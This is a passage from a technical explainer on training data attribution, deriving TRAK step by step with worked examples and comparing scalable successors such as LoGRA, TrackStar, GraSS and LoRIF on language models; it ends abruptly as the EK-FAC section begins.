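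The retrained networks are discarded once their margins are saved, so a later query requires either training a new pool or having kept every network. In *ModelPred*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2022) criticize datamodels for needing a new regression for every query. They also point out that a datamodel can't predict the effect of training examples outside the original set, because it ignores what the examples contain. They instead train a neural network to predict the trained model's parameters from the training examples themselves. That network also has to learn from many retrained models.

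This approach is impractical for large language models because each observation in the regression requires a complete training run. Suppose that pretraining a model takes 1,000 GPU-days, which is small by current standards. Training 300,000 versions on half the data each would take 150 million GPU-days, or about four years on 100,000 GPUs. The number of documents is a lesser obstacle, at least if few of them matter for any one query. Under the $k\log n$ rule of Lin and colleagues, going from 50,000 examples to a billion only about doubles the number of runs for the same $k$. Their method also allows grouping documents by website or author, which would reduce the number of unknowns, but each run would take as much compute as before. Repeated retraining is more realistic for a short LoRA fine-tune, where a single run takes little compute.

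## How TRAK replaces retraining with projected gradients

A datamodel needs a full training run for every observation in its regression. TRAK is meant to predict the same retraining outcomes from far fewer trained networks, between five and a hundred in most experiments. It relies on a formula that Daryl Pregibon published in 1981, which estimates leave-one-out effects well for logistic regression. Logistic regression is a simple model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and if a trained network behaves roughly like one, the formula should roughly work for the network too.

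Park and colleagues build the estimator in five steps:

1. Approximate the trained network by a linear function of its parameters, which turns training into logistic regression with gradients as inputs.
2. Shorten the gradients with a random projection.
3. Apply the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression.
4. Average the results over several networks trained on random subsets of the data.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the rest.

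### Reducing many classes to one question

Logistic regression handles two outcomes, but a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, chooses among 1,000 classes. Splitting the task into two-class problems would produce on the order of a million of them. Park and colleagues consider only whether the network gives the correct class. If $p$ is the probability of that class, the model output function is the log-odds,

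$$f(z;\theta)=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the usual classification loss becomes

$$-\log p=\log\left(1+e^{-f}\right).$$

This is exactly the loss of a logistic regression in which every label is "yes". At $p=0.9$, for example, $e^{-f}$ is $0.1/0.9=0.111$, and $\log(1+0.111)=0.105$, which is also $-\log 0.9$. The identity holds for any number of classes, but it requires knowing the query's correct class. For an unlabeled query, the network's predicted class is a natural substitute.

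The log-odds are a smooth version of the margin that datamodels use. In terms of the network's raw scores $s_c$, with $y$ the correct class,

$$f=s_y-\log\sum_{c\neq y}e^{s_c}.$$

The datamodel margin subtracts the highest wrong score instead of this sum over all the wrong scores. With raw scores of 3 for the correct class and 1 and 0 for the others, the datamodel margin is 2 and the log-odds are 1.69.

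### Replacing the network with a linear model

Let $\theta^\star$ be the trained parameters and $g(z)=\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)$ the gradient of the output. The first-order Taylor expansion around $\theta^\star$ is

$$\hat f(z;\theta)=f(z;\theta^\star)+g(z)^\top(\theta-\theta^\star).$$

This approximation is good near $\theta^\star$ and worsens further away. For instance, the linear approximation of $\theta^2$ at $\theta=3$ is $9+6(\theta-3)$. At $\theta=3.1$ it gives 9.6 instead of 9.61, but at $\theta=4$ it gives 15 instead of 16. TRAK therefore depends on retrained parameters staying fairly close to the original ones, or at least on the outputs behaving as if they did.

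Collecting the terms that don't depend on $\theta$ into a constant $b(z)$ gives $\hat f(z;\theta)=g(z)^\top\theta+b(z)$. Substituting this into the loss, with $g_i$ and $b_i$ for training example $i$, turns training into the problem of minimizing

$$\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{-(g_i^\top\theta+b_i)}\right).$$

This is a logistic regression. Its inputs are the gradients $g_i$ instead of the images or sentences, and its weights are the network's parameters.

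The dot product $g(z)^\top g(z')$ measures how much a small training step that raises the output on one example also raises it on the other. Researchers call this function the empirical neural tangent kernel, where a kernel is a measure of similarity between two examples. In theory, the kernel stays almost constant while an extremely wide network trains, so the network behaves like its linear approximation throughout. In a network of ordinary size the kernel changes, so researchers call it "empirical" when they compute it from the actual network. Park and colleagues compute it after training, which is why they named their method TRAK, for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel".

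Earlier research suggests that these gradients change quickly in the first phase of training and stay roughly fixed in the second. TRAK models only the second phase, and Park and colleagues say the first may account for part of the remaining error.

The choice of output function determines how much of the calculation is linearized. TRAK linearizes the log-odds, which makes the network's part of the calculation linear while the loss remains a curved function of the output. If the output were the loss itself, the approximate loss would be linear in the parameters, so it would have no minimum, and the leave-one-out formula would have no curvature matrix to invert. If nothing were linearized in advance, the formula would have to account for all of the network's nonlinearity, much as an influence function with the full Hessian does.

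### Shrinking the gradients

Each input to this logistic regression has as many entries as the network has parameters, often millions or billions. Park and colleagues multiply every gradient by a random matrix $P$ with one row per parameter and $k$ columns:

$$\phi(z)=P^\top g(z).$$

The entries of $P$ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The projection dimension $k$ ranges from 1,000 to 20,000 in the TRAK paper's main experiments.

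Random projection preserves dot products on average. In a simple case, the projection has one column, and each of its entries is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The vectors $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$ have a dot product of 5. If the column is $(1,1)$, they become 4 and 3, with a product of 12. If it is $(1,-1)$, they become 2 and $-1$, with a product of $-2$. Flipping both signs in the column changes neither product, so the average over all four possible columns is 5, which equals the original dot product. One column gives a very noisy estimate, but averaging over thousands of columns removes most of the noise.

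The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a random projection of any finite set of vectors into enough dimensions will, with high probability, preserve all the distances between them to within a chosen percentage. The required number of dimensions, $k$, grows with the logarithm of the number of vectors and doesn't depend on their original number of dimensions. The error in a dot product is proportional to the product of the two vectors' lengths. For perpendicular vectors of length 1, the estimated dot product is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.016 at $k=4{,}000$. That error is negligible for two closely related examples, but it can exceed the true dot product for two that are barely related.

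When the entries of the projection matrix have variance 1, the projected dot products are about $k$ times too large. This factor cancels in the final formula, which also divides by a matrix built from the same projected gradients.

Park and colleagues justify the projection by considering how the linear model trains. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the output on a query changes at the rate

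$$\sum_i(1-p_i)\,g_i^\top g(z),$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of the correct class for training example $i$. The gradients enter only through dot products, so a model trained on projected gradients should follow nearly the same path. However, the leave-one-out formula also inverts a matrix. As Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, point out, preserving distances doesn't settle what a projection does to an inverse. They also identify an error that arises when part of the query's gradient lies in directions that no training gradient covers. After projection, that part can leak into the scores.

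### The one-step Newton formula

At the minimum of the logistic regression loss on projected gradients, the gradients of all the training losses sum to zero. Example $i$ contributes $-(1-p_i)\phi_i$ to that sum, so removing it leaves a total gradient of $(1-p_i)\phi_i$, and the old parameters are no longer optimal.

Newton's method fits a quadratic to the loss at the current parameters and moves to the quadratic's minimum. This step is minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient. Full retraining would correspond to repeating the step until the parameters converge, but the formula includes only one step.

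Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with the projected gradients of all $n$ training examples as rows, and $R$ the diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$. The Hessian of the full loss is $\Phi^\top R\,\Phi$. Removing example $i$ subtracts $p_i(1-p_i)\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ from it. The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse after a change of this kind without a new inversion, and the predicted effect on the query is

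$$f(S)-f(S\setminus z_i)\approx\frac{\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i}{1-h_i}\,(1-p_i),$$

where

$$h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i^\top(\Phi^\top R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i .$$

The number $h_i$ is the leverage of example $i$, its share in determining its own fitted output. Dividing by $1-h_i$ corrects for the fact that deleting an example also removes its contribution to the curvature. When we fitted a mean to 1, 2, 3 and 10 earlier, the influence function predicted that deleting the 10 would change the mean by $-1.5$, but the true change was $-2$. Each of the four points has a leverage of $1/4$, so the corrected estimate is $-1.5/(1-1/4) = -2$, which matches the true change exactly.

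Park and colleagues drop two terms, the matrix $R$ and the denominator $1-h_i$, because including them didn't improve the scores in their tests. The estimator for one network is then

$$\tau_i=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

Dropping the denominator hardly changes the order of the scores if it would have raised them all by a similar factor. The leverages always add up to $k$, so their average is $k/n$, which is 0.08 for 4,000 dimensions and 50,000 examples. At 20,000 dimensions, the setting for CIFAR-10, the average is 0.4, and the denominator would raise a typical score by two-thirds. Dropping it shrinks scores the most for examples with unusually high leverage.

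The constants $b_i$ do not appear in the formula either, because they affect it only through the probabilities $p_i$, which Park and colleagues take from the real network.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum. When a network has more parameters than training examples, its linear approximation can usually raise the log-odds of every training example at once, so the loss can keep falling toward zero without reaching a minimum. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proves its main theorems about TRAK only for models with fewer parameters than examples. In that setting, the paper finds that the single Newton step adds very little error compared with the linear approximation and the projection.

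The same derivation works for other losses that are convex in the output. The factor $1-p_i$ then becomes the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For half the squared error, the factor is the target minus the prediction.

### A calculation with three examples

Take three training examples with projected gradients $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$. The network gives their correct classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, so the weights $1-p_i$ are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The query's projected gradient is $(1,1)$. Adding up the three outer products gives

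$$\Phi^\top\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}5&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse turns $(1,1)$ into $(0.444,\,0.111)$. Its dot product with each training gradient, times the weight, is the score.

| Projected gradient | Raw dot product | After the inverse matrix | Weight $1-p_i$ | TRAK score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
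| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.444 | 0.1 | 0.044 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.556 | 0.5 | 0.278 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.222 | 0.2 | 0.044 |

By raw dot product, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$ tie for first place. Applying the inverse matrix drops $(0,2)$ to last place, because the inverse downweights the second coordinate, where the training gradients are large. Most of that size comes from $(0,2)$ itself, which contributes 4 of the 5 in the lower right corner of the matrix before inversion. An example therefore can't get a high score just by having a long gradient.

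The weights then reduce the scores of examples that the network already fits well. After the inversion, $(1,0)$ had twice the value of $(0,2)$, but it has half the weight, so their scores end up equal. The network gives the correct class of $(1,1)$ a probability of only 0.5, so that example has the largest weight and its lead in score grows.

The inverse also divides credit among duplicates. Adding a second copy of $(1,1)$ to the training set lowers the score of each copy from 0.278 to 0.179, while their raw dot products stay at 2.

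Restoring the two dropped terms would change the original three scores to 0.40, 6.34 and 1.60. The same example would still have the highest score, but $(0,2)$ would have four times the score of $(1,0)$. The difference is this large because three examples in two dimensions have an average leverage of $2/3$, far higher than in a typical application.

### Averaging over networks

A network's scores depend on its random starting weights as well as its data, so Park and colleagues average the scores from $M$ networks. They train each network on a different random subset, typically half of the training set. In the full training set, leaving out an example that has copies changes little because the copies remain. Averaging the effects over random subsets, which may exclude the copies, brings the scores closer to those that datamodels estimate.

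In the implementation, every network contributes to the scores of all training examples, including those outside its own training subset. The Newton formula strictly applies only to examples the network trained on, because it starts from an optimum that the removed example helped to determine. Including the other examples still gave slightly better results.

Each network also gets its own random projection, so averaging across networks reduces the noise from the projections as well as the noise from training. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) uses the same arrangement with 4,096 dimensions.

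TRAK averages the two factors of the score separately and then multiplies them:

$$\tau_i=\left[\frac1M\sum_m(1-p_{m,i})\right]\left[\frac1M\sum_m\phi_m(z)^\top(\Phi_m^\top\Phi_m)^{-1}\phi_{m,i}\right].$$

Park and colleagues give numerical stability as the main reason. A network trained on an example often fits it almost perfectly, so $1-p_{m,i}$ is close to zero, while the value may be much larger for a network that wasn't trained on it. If we multiplied before averaging, the few networks with large values would largely determine the score. Averaging separately gives every network's gradients equal weight.

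The two procedures can give quite different numbers. Suppose one network has $1-p=0.1$ and a gradient factor of 0.8, and another has 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying the factors within each network gives 0.08 and 0.10, which average 0.09. Averaging each factor across networks before multiplying gives $0.3\times0.5=0.15$. The gap of 0.06 is the negative of the covariance between the two factors, and Tong and colleagues note that it generally doesn't vanish as $M$ grows. They argue that it distorts the size of the scores but doesn't remove the separation between strongly and weakly influential examples.

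### Removing small scores

The last step, soft-thresholding, moves each score toward zero by $\lambda$, or to exactly zero if the score is within $\lambda$ of zero. The L1 penalty has the same effect on datamodel weights and is used for the same reason. With $\lambda=0.05$, the three scores in the example become 0, 0.228 and 0.

Park and colleagues choose the threshold by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one with the highest linear datamodeling score. The score requires networks trained on random subsets of the data. They already have such networks, so choosing the threshold needs no extra training.

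In practice, TRAK fixes the number of nonzero scores and lets $\lambda$ vary between queries. For ImageNet, it skips the cross-validation and keeps 1,000 scores, since each class has about 1,300 training images. Thresholding helped for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not for the two-class tasks, perhaps because an output depends on more of the training examples when there are only two classes.

### CLIP and masked language models

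The log-odds output also extends to models that don't look like classifiers. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with captions. For each image in a batch, it assigns a probability to every caption in the batch, and for each caption it does the same with the images. Its loss is $-\log p_1-\log p_2$, where $p_1$ is the probability of the correct caption and $p_2$ the probability of the correct image. Park and colleagues use the sum of the two log-odds as the output:

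$$f=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}+\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A masked language model learns to fill in tokens (words or pieces of words) removed from a text, such as "Paris" in "__ is the capital of France". Predicting each missing token is a classification problem with one class for every token in the vocabulary. The output is again a sum of log-odds, one for each missing token.

The reduction to logistic regression isn't exact in these cases, because the loss doesn't depend only on the sum of the log-odds. For example, log-odds of 2 and 2 give a total loss of 0.25, while log-odds of 4 and 0 have the same sum but give a total loss of 0.71. For a single classification, the loss depends only on $f$, so the problem doesn't arise.

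Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have no correct class. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) applies TRAK to them with the training loss as the output function. Park and colleagues advise against this choice for classifiers, but the objection is weaker here because a diffusion model's loss is a squared error and TRAK's formula leaves out the curvature of the loss anyway.

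### Generating the projection matrix

The projection matrix can be far larger than the network. For a model with 300 million weights and $k=1{,}024$, it has about 307 billion entries, which take up more than a terabyte at four bytes each. The projected gradient of one example takes up only four kilobytes.

One solution is to generate the matrix in blocks and discard each block after use. The GPU still has to write every block to its memory and read it back, and this traffic becomes the bottleneck. Park and colleagues instead wrote a projection kernel, a small GPU program unrelated to the tangent kernel. It generates each coefficient as it multiplies and never stores it, so the GPU only has to read the gradients from memory and write the results back. The coefficients come from a pseudo-random generator, so the program can produce the same matrix again for a later query.

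The program splits each gradient into roughly 100 blocks, projects them in parallel and adds up the results. It also reuses each coefficient for all the gradients in a batch. On the researchers' hardware, this was more than 200 times faster than generating the matrix in blocks.

Each training example still requires a multiplication with every one of the 307 billion coefficients. Researchers at Google DeepMind list this as a limitation because the running time grows with the projection dimension and the method needs specialized GPU code. According to *GraSS* (2025), TRAK's official code uses a faster method, based on structured random matrices, that avoids most of the multiplications, but Park and colleagues describe an ordinary dense projection.

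### What TRAK shares with influence functions

For a single network, TRAK is a form of influence function. With the log-odds as the output $f$, the influence formula is $\nabla f(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i)$. We can replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which here is the average of $p_j(1-p_j)\,g_jg_j^\top$ over the training examples. Projecting all the gradients and setting every $p_j(1-p_j)$ to 1 then gives TRAK's single-network formula, apart from the sign and a factor of $n$.

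With more than two classes, this matrix differs from the Gauss-Newton matrix that other influence methods use. TRAK treats the log-odds of the correct class as the network's only output, so each example contributes curvature in a single direction, whereas the other methods use all the raw class scores, which lets one example contribute curvature in several directions.

Like damping, the projection can make the Gauss-Newton matrix invertible. The full matrix has no inverse when there are more parameters than training examples. After projection to 4,000 dimensions, 10,000 gradients are normally enough to cover every direction, so the inverse exists. Park and colleagues therefore add no damping. The inverse can exist only if the projection dimension $k$ is no larger than the number of training examples, and even then the matrix can be close to singular. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training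 Data Attribution* adds a damping term in its diffusion experiments for numerical stability.

Influence estimation used random projection before TRAK. Park and colleagues cite a 2016 method that used it for generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, and a 2021 method that used linearized networks to approximate influence functions. TRAK extends the projected Gauss-Newton form with the log-odds output, averaging over networks trained on random subsets, and thresholding.

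Unlike a datamodel, TRAK can handle a new query without fitting a new regression. Sindlinger and colleagues note that it is enough to store each training example's projected gradient once and reuse it for every query. TRAK must keep one set of projected gradients for each of the $M$ networks, along with the networks themselves. A new query requires one gradient and one projection per network, followed by dot products with the stored vectors.

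## Storing and searching projected gradients for billion-parameter models

TRAK's stored gradients are manageable for a small image classifier. For a language model trained on hundreds of millions of documents, the projected gradients fill many terabytes, and the matrix that TRAK inverts can be too large for a GPU's memory. Methods published since 2024 have extended the approach to a model with 70 billion parameters, mostly by changing how they project and store the gradients.

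### Two costs that grow with the projection dimension

An index that stores projected gradients for $n$ training examples contains $nk$ numbers, where $k$ is the projection dimension. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) built an index for C4, a web corpus of 365 million short documents. At $k=65{,}536$ and four bytes per number, the index takes up 96 trillion bytes, which matches the 87 TB they report if a terabyte means $2^{40}$ bytes. Scoring a query requires reading the whole index.

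The index grows in proportion to $k$, the curvature matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has $k^2$ entries, and inverting it takes work proportional to $k^3$. Using a separate matrix for each layer reduces the matrix storage and inversion work but doesn't change how fast they grow with $k$.

A small $k$ would solve both problems but make the scores much less accurate. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured this drop in accuracy on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using 232,585 training passages of 512 tokens each. It compared scores from LoGRA, a projection method for large models, with retrained networks at several projection dimensions.

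| Projection dimension, relative to the smallest | LDS | Index | Curvature entries, relative to the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 1 |
| 4 | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 16 |
| 16 | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 256 |

The largest index is roughly a thousand times the size of the text it covers. It is more accurate than smaller ones because its longer vectors preserve dot products more precisely and its projected curvature matrix covers more directions.

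Chang and colleagues saw the same pattern on larger models. For models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, accuracy began to level off at about 65,536 dimensions. For their 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was still rising when they stopped adding dimensions because of the index's size. They suspect that their task, recalling facts about many people and places, needs more dimensions than most.

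Skipping the curvature matrix works poorly. With the same 575 GiB index, plain dot products between projected gradients reached an LDS of only 0.058.

### LoGRA: projecting each layer from both sides

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) calculate in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that an ordinary projection matrix for an 8-billion-parameter model would take up 128 TB at $k\approx4{,}000$. TRAK never stores that matrix, but it still needs each example's full gradient, which takes up 32 GB for a model this size. Their method, LoGRA, needs neither the large matrix nor the full gradient.

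LoGRA uses the structure of a linear layer's gradient. Let $x_t$ be the layer's input at token $t$, and $\delta_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. The gradient for the weight matrix is the sum of the outer products $\delta_t x_t^\top$. LoGRA multiplies this matrix by a thin random matrix on each side, $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$:

$$P_{\text{out}}^\top\Bigl(\sum_t\delta_t x_t^\top\Bigr)P_{\text{in}}=\sum_t\bigl(P_{\text{out}}^\top\delta_t\bigr)\bigl(P_{\text{in}}^\top x_t\bigr)^\top .$$

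The right-hand side shortens the two vectors before multiplying them, so the program never forms the full gradient. For example, take $\delta=(1,2)$ and $x=(3,1)$, and project $\delta$ with the single column $(1,1)$ and $x$ with $(1,-1)$. The full gradient has the rows $(3,1)$ and $(6,2)$, and projecting it from both sides gives 6. Shortening the vectors first gives 3 and 2, which also multiply to 6.

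LoGRA uses two thin matrices to reduce the gradient of a 4096 by 4096 layer to 64 by 64. Together they have 524,288 entries, while an ordinary projection matrix would have about 69 billion. Across the 8-billion-parameter model, the thin matrices take up about 1 GB instead of 128 TB. According to Chang and colleagues, the paper that introduced TracIn had already described an equivalent two-sided projection.

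The implementation resembles LoRA. Choe and colleagues add a small side path to each layer, so the layer outputs $Wx+P_{\text{out}}BP_{\text{in}}^\top x$. Because $B=0$, the side path doesn't change the model's output, but the gradient with respect to $B$ is exactly the projected gradient, which ordinary training software can compute. LoGRA then inverts the curvature matrix of these projected gradients layer by layer and scores examples with the usual influence formula.

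Choe and colleagues applied LoGRA to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text, most of which they assumed was in the model's training data. The index took up 3.5 TB, and at the measured speed, one A100 GPU would build it in about 59 hours. They couldn't check the scores by retraining a model this large, but they could for three small models. On those, LoGRA was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC, a method that keeps gradients at full length, and clearly more accurate than the other methods they tested.

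### TrackStar and the tail-patch score

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, combines two-sided projection with several corrections. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 themselves, so their index covers every document it had seen. TrackStar processes the gradient $g=\nabla L$ of each training document and each query in the same way:

$$\phi=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{g}{\sqrt V},\qquad \text{score}(z_i,z)=\frac{\phi_i^\top\phi(z)}{\lVert\phi_i\rVert\,\lVert\phi(z)\rVert}.$$

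1. Divide each entry of the gradient by the square root of $V$, the optimizer's estimate of that entry's average square. This corrects for curvature one parameter at a time.
2. Project the result from both sides. The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, which Chang and colleagues arrange in eight groups with two parts each. Each of the 16 parts becomes a 64 by 64 matrix, for 65,536 numbers in total.
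3. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is a curvature matrix of projected gradients. Because both sides of the dot product get this factor, together they contribute $R^{-1}$. Treating the 16 parts separately cuts $R$ from 4.3 billion entries to 268 million.
4. Divide by the vector's length, which makes the score a cosine similarity.

$R$ also contains gradients of the queries. Most of the test queries came from templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", so their gradients share components that depend on the wording rather than the fact. Including these gradients in $R$ makes the inverse shrink those components.

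Checking the scores with an LDS would have required pretraining the model many times. Chang and colleagues therefore introduced the tail-patch score. They train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved example and measure how much the probability of the query's target text changes. They average this change over the ten highest-ranked examples and over all queries.

The table gives results for 5,415 facts, with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences as candidates.

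| How the sentences were chosen | Tail-patch score | Facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | −0.02% | 0.1% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.35% | 11.4% |
| Dot product of length-normalized gradients | 0.65% | 35.8% |
| The same, with $R$ from training gradients only | 0.85% | 39.9% |
| TrackStar | 0.90% | 49.6% |
| BM25 keyword search | 0.41% | 77.3% |
| Known supporting sentences | 0.52% | – |

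TRAK fails here partly because it doesn't normalize gradient lengths and because it applies its $1-p$ factor once per passage, using the average probability. Chang and colleagues found that applying the factor this way works much worse than applying it to each token. Their version of TRAK did well in an easier test with only 300 distractor sentences per query, so success on a small candidate set is weak evidence that a method will work on a full corpus.

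Keyword search is much better at finding sentences that state the fact, but TrackStar's sentences raise the model's probability of the answer about twice as much. On the full C4 corpus, the tail-patch scores were 2.11% for TrackStar and 0.83% for keyword search. Many of TrackStar's top documents make the answer more likely without stating the fact. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top document said that he was born in Amsterdam.

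The tail-patch score favors gradient methods to some extent, because they select examples whose gradients point in a direction that helps the query. It also measures the effect of training on an example once more at the end, which can differ from the effect of never training on it. If the model learned a fact from an example early on, that example's gradient may be close to zero by the end of training.

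### GraSS: cheaper projection

LoGRA still multiplies every $x_t$ and $\delta_t$ by a dense random matrix. *GraSS* replaces this with two operations that take less computation. The first discards most of the gradient's entries, either at random or with a mask learned from gradient dot products. The second is a sparse projection, which adds each remaining entry, with a random sign, to one randomly chosen position in a shorter vector. For instance, the entries 5, −2 and 1 could go to positions 1, 2 and 1 with signs +, + and −, which gives $(4,-2)$. Like a dense random projection, the sparse projection roughly preserves dot products.

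FactGraSS, a version of GraSS for linear layers, avoids forming the full gradient. To get 4,096 numbers for a layer, it keeps 128 entries of the input and 128 of the output gradient, forms the 128 by 128 matrix of their products, and applies the sparse projection to its 16,384 entries. On GPT-2 small, this took 6.3 seconds instead of LoGRA's 22.2, with almost the same LDS (0.236 versus 0.234). On a music model, however, GraSS cut the projection time from 270 seconds to under 3 but lowered the LDS from 0.40 to 0.34.

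On Llama-3.1-8B, FactGraSS projected gradients about 2.7 times as fast as LoGRA, but building the index was only about 17% faster because the model's forward and backward passes take most of the time. The stored vectors are the same length as LoGRA's, so the index is no smaller and queries are no faster.

### LoRIF: compressing the index and the curvature

LoRIF compresses LoGRA's projected gradients further. For each example and layer, LoGRA stores a $d_2 \times d_1$ matrix. LoRIF stores a rank-one approximation $uv^\top$, which needs $d_1+d_2$ numbers instead of $d_1d_2$. For a GPT-2 small layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, if the projection divides both dimensions by four, the matrix has 147,456 entries and the two vectors have 960 in total. The dot product of two approximations $uv^\top$ and $u'v'^\top$ is $(u^\top u')(v^\top v')$.

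This approximation is crude. In GPT-2 small and a 7-billion-parameter model, a rank-one matrix captured only 30% to 39% of the squared norm of a typical projected gradient. It is still worthwhile because it frees storage for a larger projection. Doubling both $d_1$ and $d_2$ quadruples the projection dimension but only doubles the storage for the two vectors. LoRIF can also keep a higher rank $c$, which takes $c$ times the storage.

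The inverse of the curvature matrix needs separate treatment. With 147,456 dimensions, one layer's matrix takes up 87 GB. LoRIF uses a truncated singular value decomposition, which finds the $r$ perpendicular directions $v_1,\dots,v_r$ along which the training gradients are largest in total. If $V$ has these directions as columns and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with the matching singular values $\sigma_j$, then

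$$\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I\approx V\Sigma^2V^\top+\lambda I .$$

The Woodbury identity gives the inverse of a matrix plus a low-rank term:

$$(A+VCV^\top)^{-1}=A^{-1}-A^{-1}V\,(C^{-1}+V^\top A^{-1}V)^{-1}\,V^\top A^{-1}.$$

Here $A=\lambda I$ and $C=\Sigma^2$, and $V^\top V=I$ because the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Substituting gives

$$(V\Sigma^2V^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda I-\frac1{\lambda^2}\,V\Bigl(\Sigma^{-2}+\frac1\lambda I\Bigr)^{-1}V^\top .$$

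The matrix in the large brackets is diagonal, so inverting it takes one division per entry. Placing the result between the projected gradients of the query and a training example gives the score:

$$\frac1\lambda\Bigl[\phi(z)^\top\phi_i-\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2+\lambda}\,\bigl(v_j^\top\phi(z)\bigr)\bigl(v_j^\top\phi_i\bigr)\Bigr].$$

LoRIF starts from the gradient dot product and removes most of the contribution of directions common in the training data. A positive score marks a helpful example. With $r=4{,}096$, the stored directions for the 87 GB layer take 2.4 GB.

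Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the only retained direction is the first coordinate, with $\sigma^2=9$. The gradients $(2,1)$ and $(3,1)$ have a dot product of 7. The correction removes 90% of the 6 contributed by the first coordinate, which leaves a score of 1.6. If the second coordinate has $\sigma^2=0.5$, the exact score is $6/10+1/1.5=1.27$. Truncation overstates the contribution of the dropped directions because it treats their curvature as zero. The error is small when $\sigma^2$ in those directions is far below the damping, and training gradients are also small there. In tests on GPT-2 small, the LDS leveled off with $r$ far below $k$.

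### Results for LoRIF

For GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues computed the LDS from 500 retrained models, the same number that Park and colleagues used. The second column gives the factor by which the projection reduces each side of a layer, so a smaller factor means a larger projection dimension.

| Method | Sides divided by | Rank kept | LDS | Index | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
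| LoGRA | 8 | full | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGRA | 16 | full | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 1 | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s |
| LoGRA | 32 | full | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| LoRIF | 16 | 1 | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 3 s |

The scores are uncertain by about ±0.01, so LoRIF and LoGRA tie in accuracy in the lower two pairs, where LoRIF's index is about nine times smaller. The most accurate LoRIF setting beats LoGRA but saves little storage and is slower to query. TrackStar scored 0.262 with a 575 GiB index.

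The improvement comes from the projection dimension. With the sides divided by four and no rank compression, the LDS rises to 0.388, but the index grows to 2,298 GiB. At the same projection dimension without the truncated decomposition, the method runs out of memory. With the same 16.6 GiB of storage, FactGraSS reached an LDS of only 0.097 because it stores full-length vectors and so must use a much smaller projection dimension. Adding a learned mask like those in FactGraSS made LoRIF's projection and compression steps 1.39 times as fast at this size, with almost no change in LDS.

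Li and colleagues also ran a small leave-one-out test. They chose 50 of 1,024 training passages at random and retrained GPT-2 small without each one in turn. Repeating this with 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs. The average rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. The 95% intervals don't overlap, but both methods leave most of the ordering unexplained, even with much of the training noise averaged out.

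The evaluation of larger models used the tail-patch score. These models were OLMo-3-7B, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, and Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million. The queries were 1,000 prompts, each paired with the model's own answer.

| Model and method | Sides divided by | Tail-patch score | Index | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGRA | 128 | 0.546% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
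| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 128 | 0.495% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 16 | 0.986% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoGRA | 512 | 0.177% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 256 | 0.262% | 334 GiB | 223 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 64 | 0.391% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

At the same projection dimension on OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF scores slightly lower than LoGRA, as expected from a lossy copy. It scores higher than LoGRA when it uses the saved storage for a larger projection dimension.

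These scores can't be compared between the two models or with those of Chang and colleagues. Li and colleagues took one training step on all the top examples together (8 for OLMo-3-7B and 48 for Apertus-70B) and tuned the learning rate by hand for each model.

### EK-FAC: keeping full gradients

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, compresses the curvature matrix and leaves the gradients at full length. It treats layers separately and computes two averages for each layer:

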